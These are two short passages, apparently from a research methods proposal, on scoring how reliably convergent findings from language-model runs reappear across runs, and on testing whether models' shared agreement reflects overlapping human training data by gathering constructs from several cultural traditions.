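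The researchers should score the test by the share of one run's convergent findings that reappear in another run with the same option ahead. This is more informative than how often two runs match overall, because most matches can come from questions that both runs leave unranked. Suppose each run leaves 80% of the questions unranked, ranks the first option higher in 10% and ranks the second higher in 10%. Two unrelated runs would match on 66% of the questions (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), but only 10% of the convergent findings from one would reappear in the other.

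Findings that survive all three rounds might still depend on something the models share, since they all learn from overlapping collections of human writing. The researchers should therefore ask people from several traditions, including some with little written philosophy, to propose their own constructs, and collect data on those too. If the new constructs overturn findings that every model agreed on, the models probably agreed because they learned from the same people.
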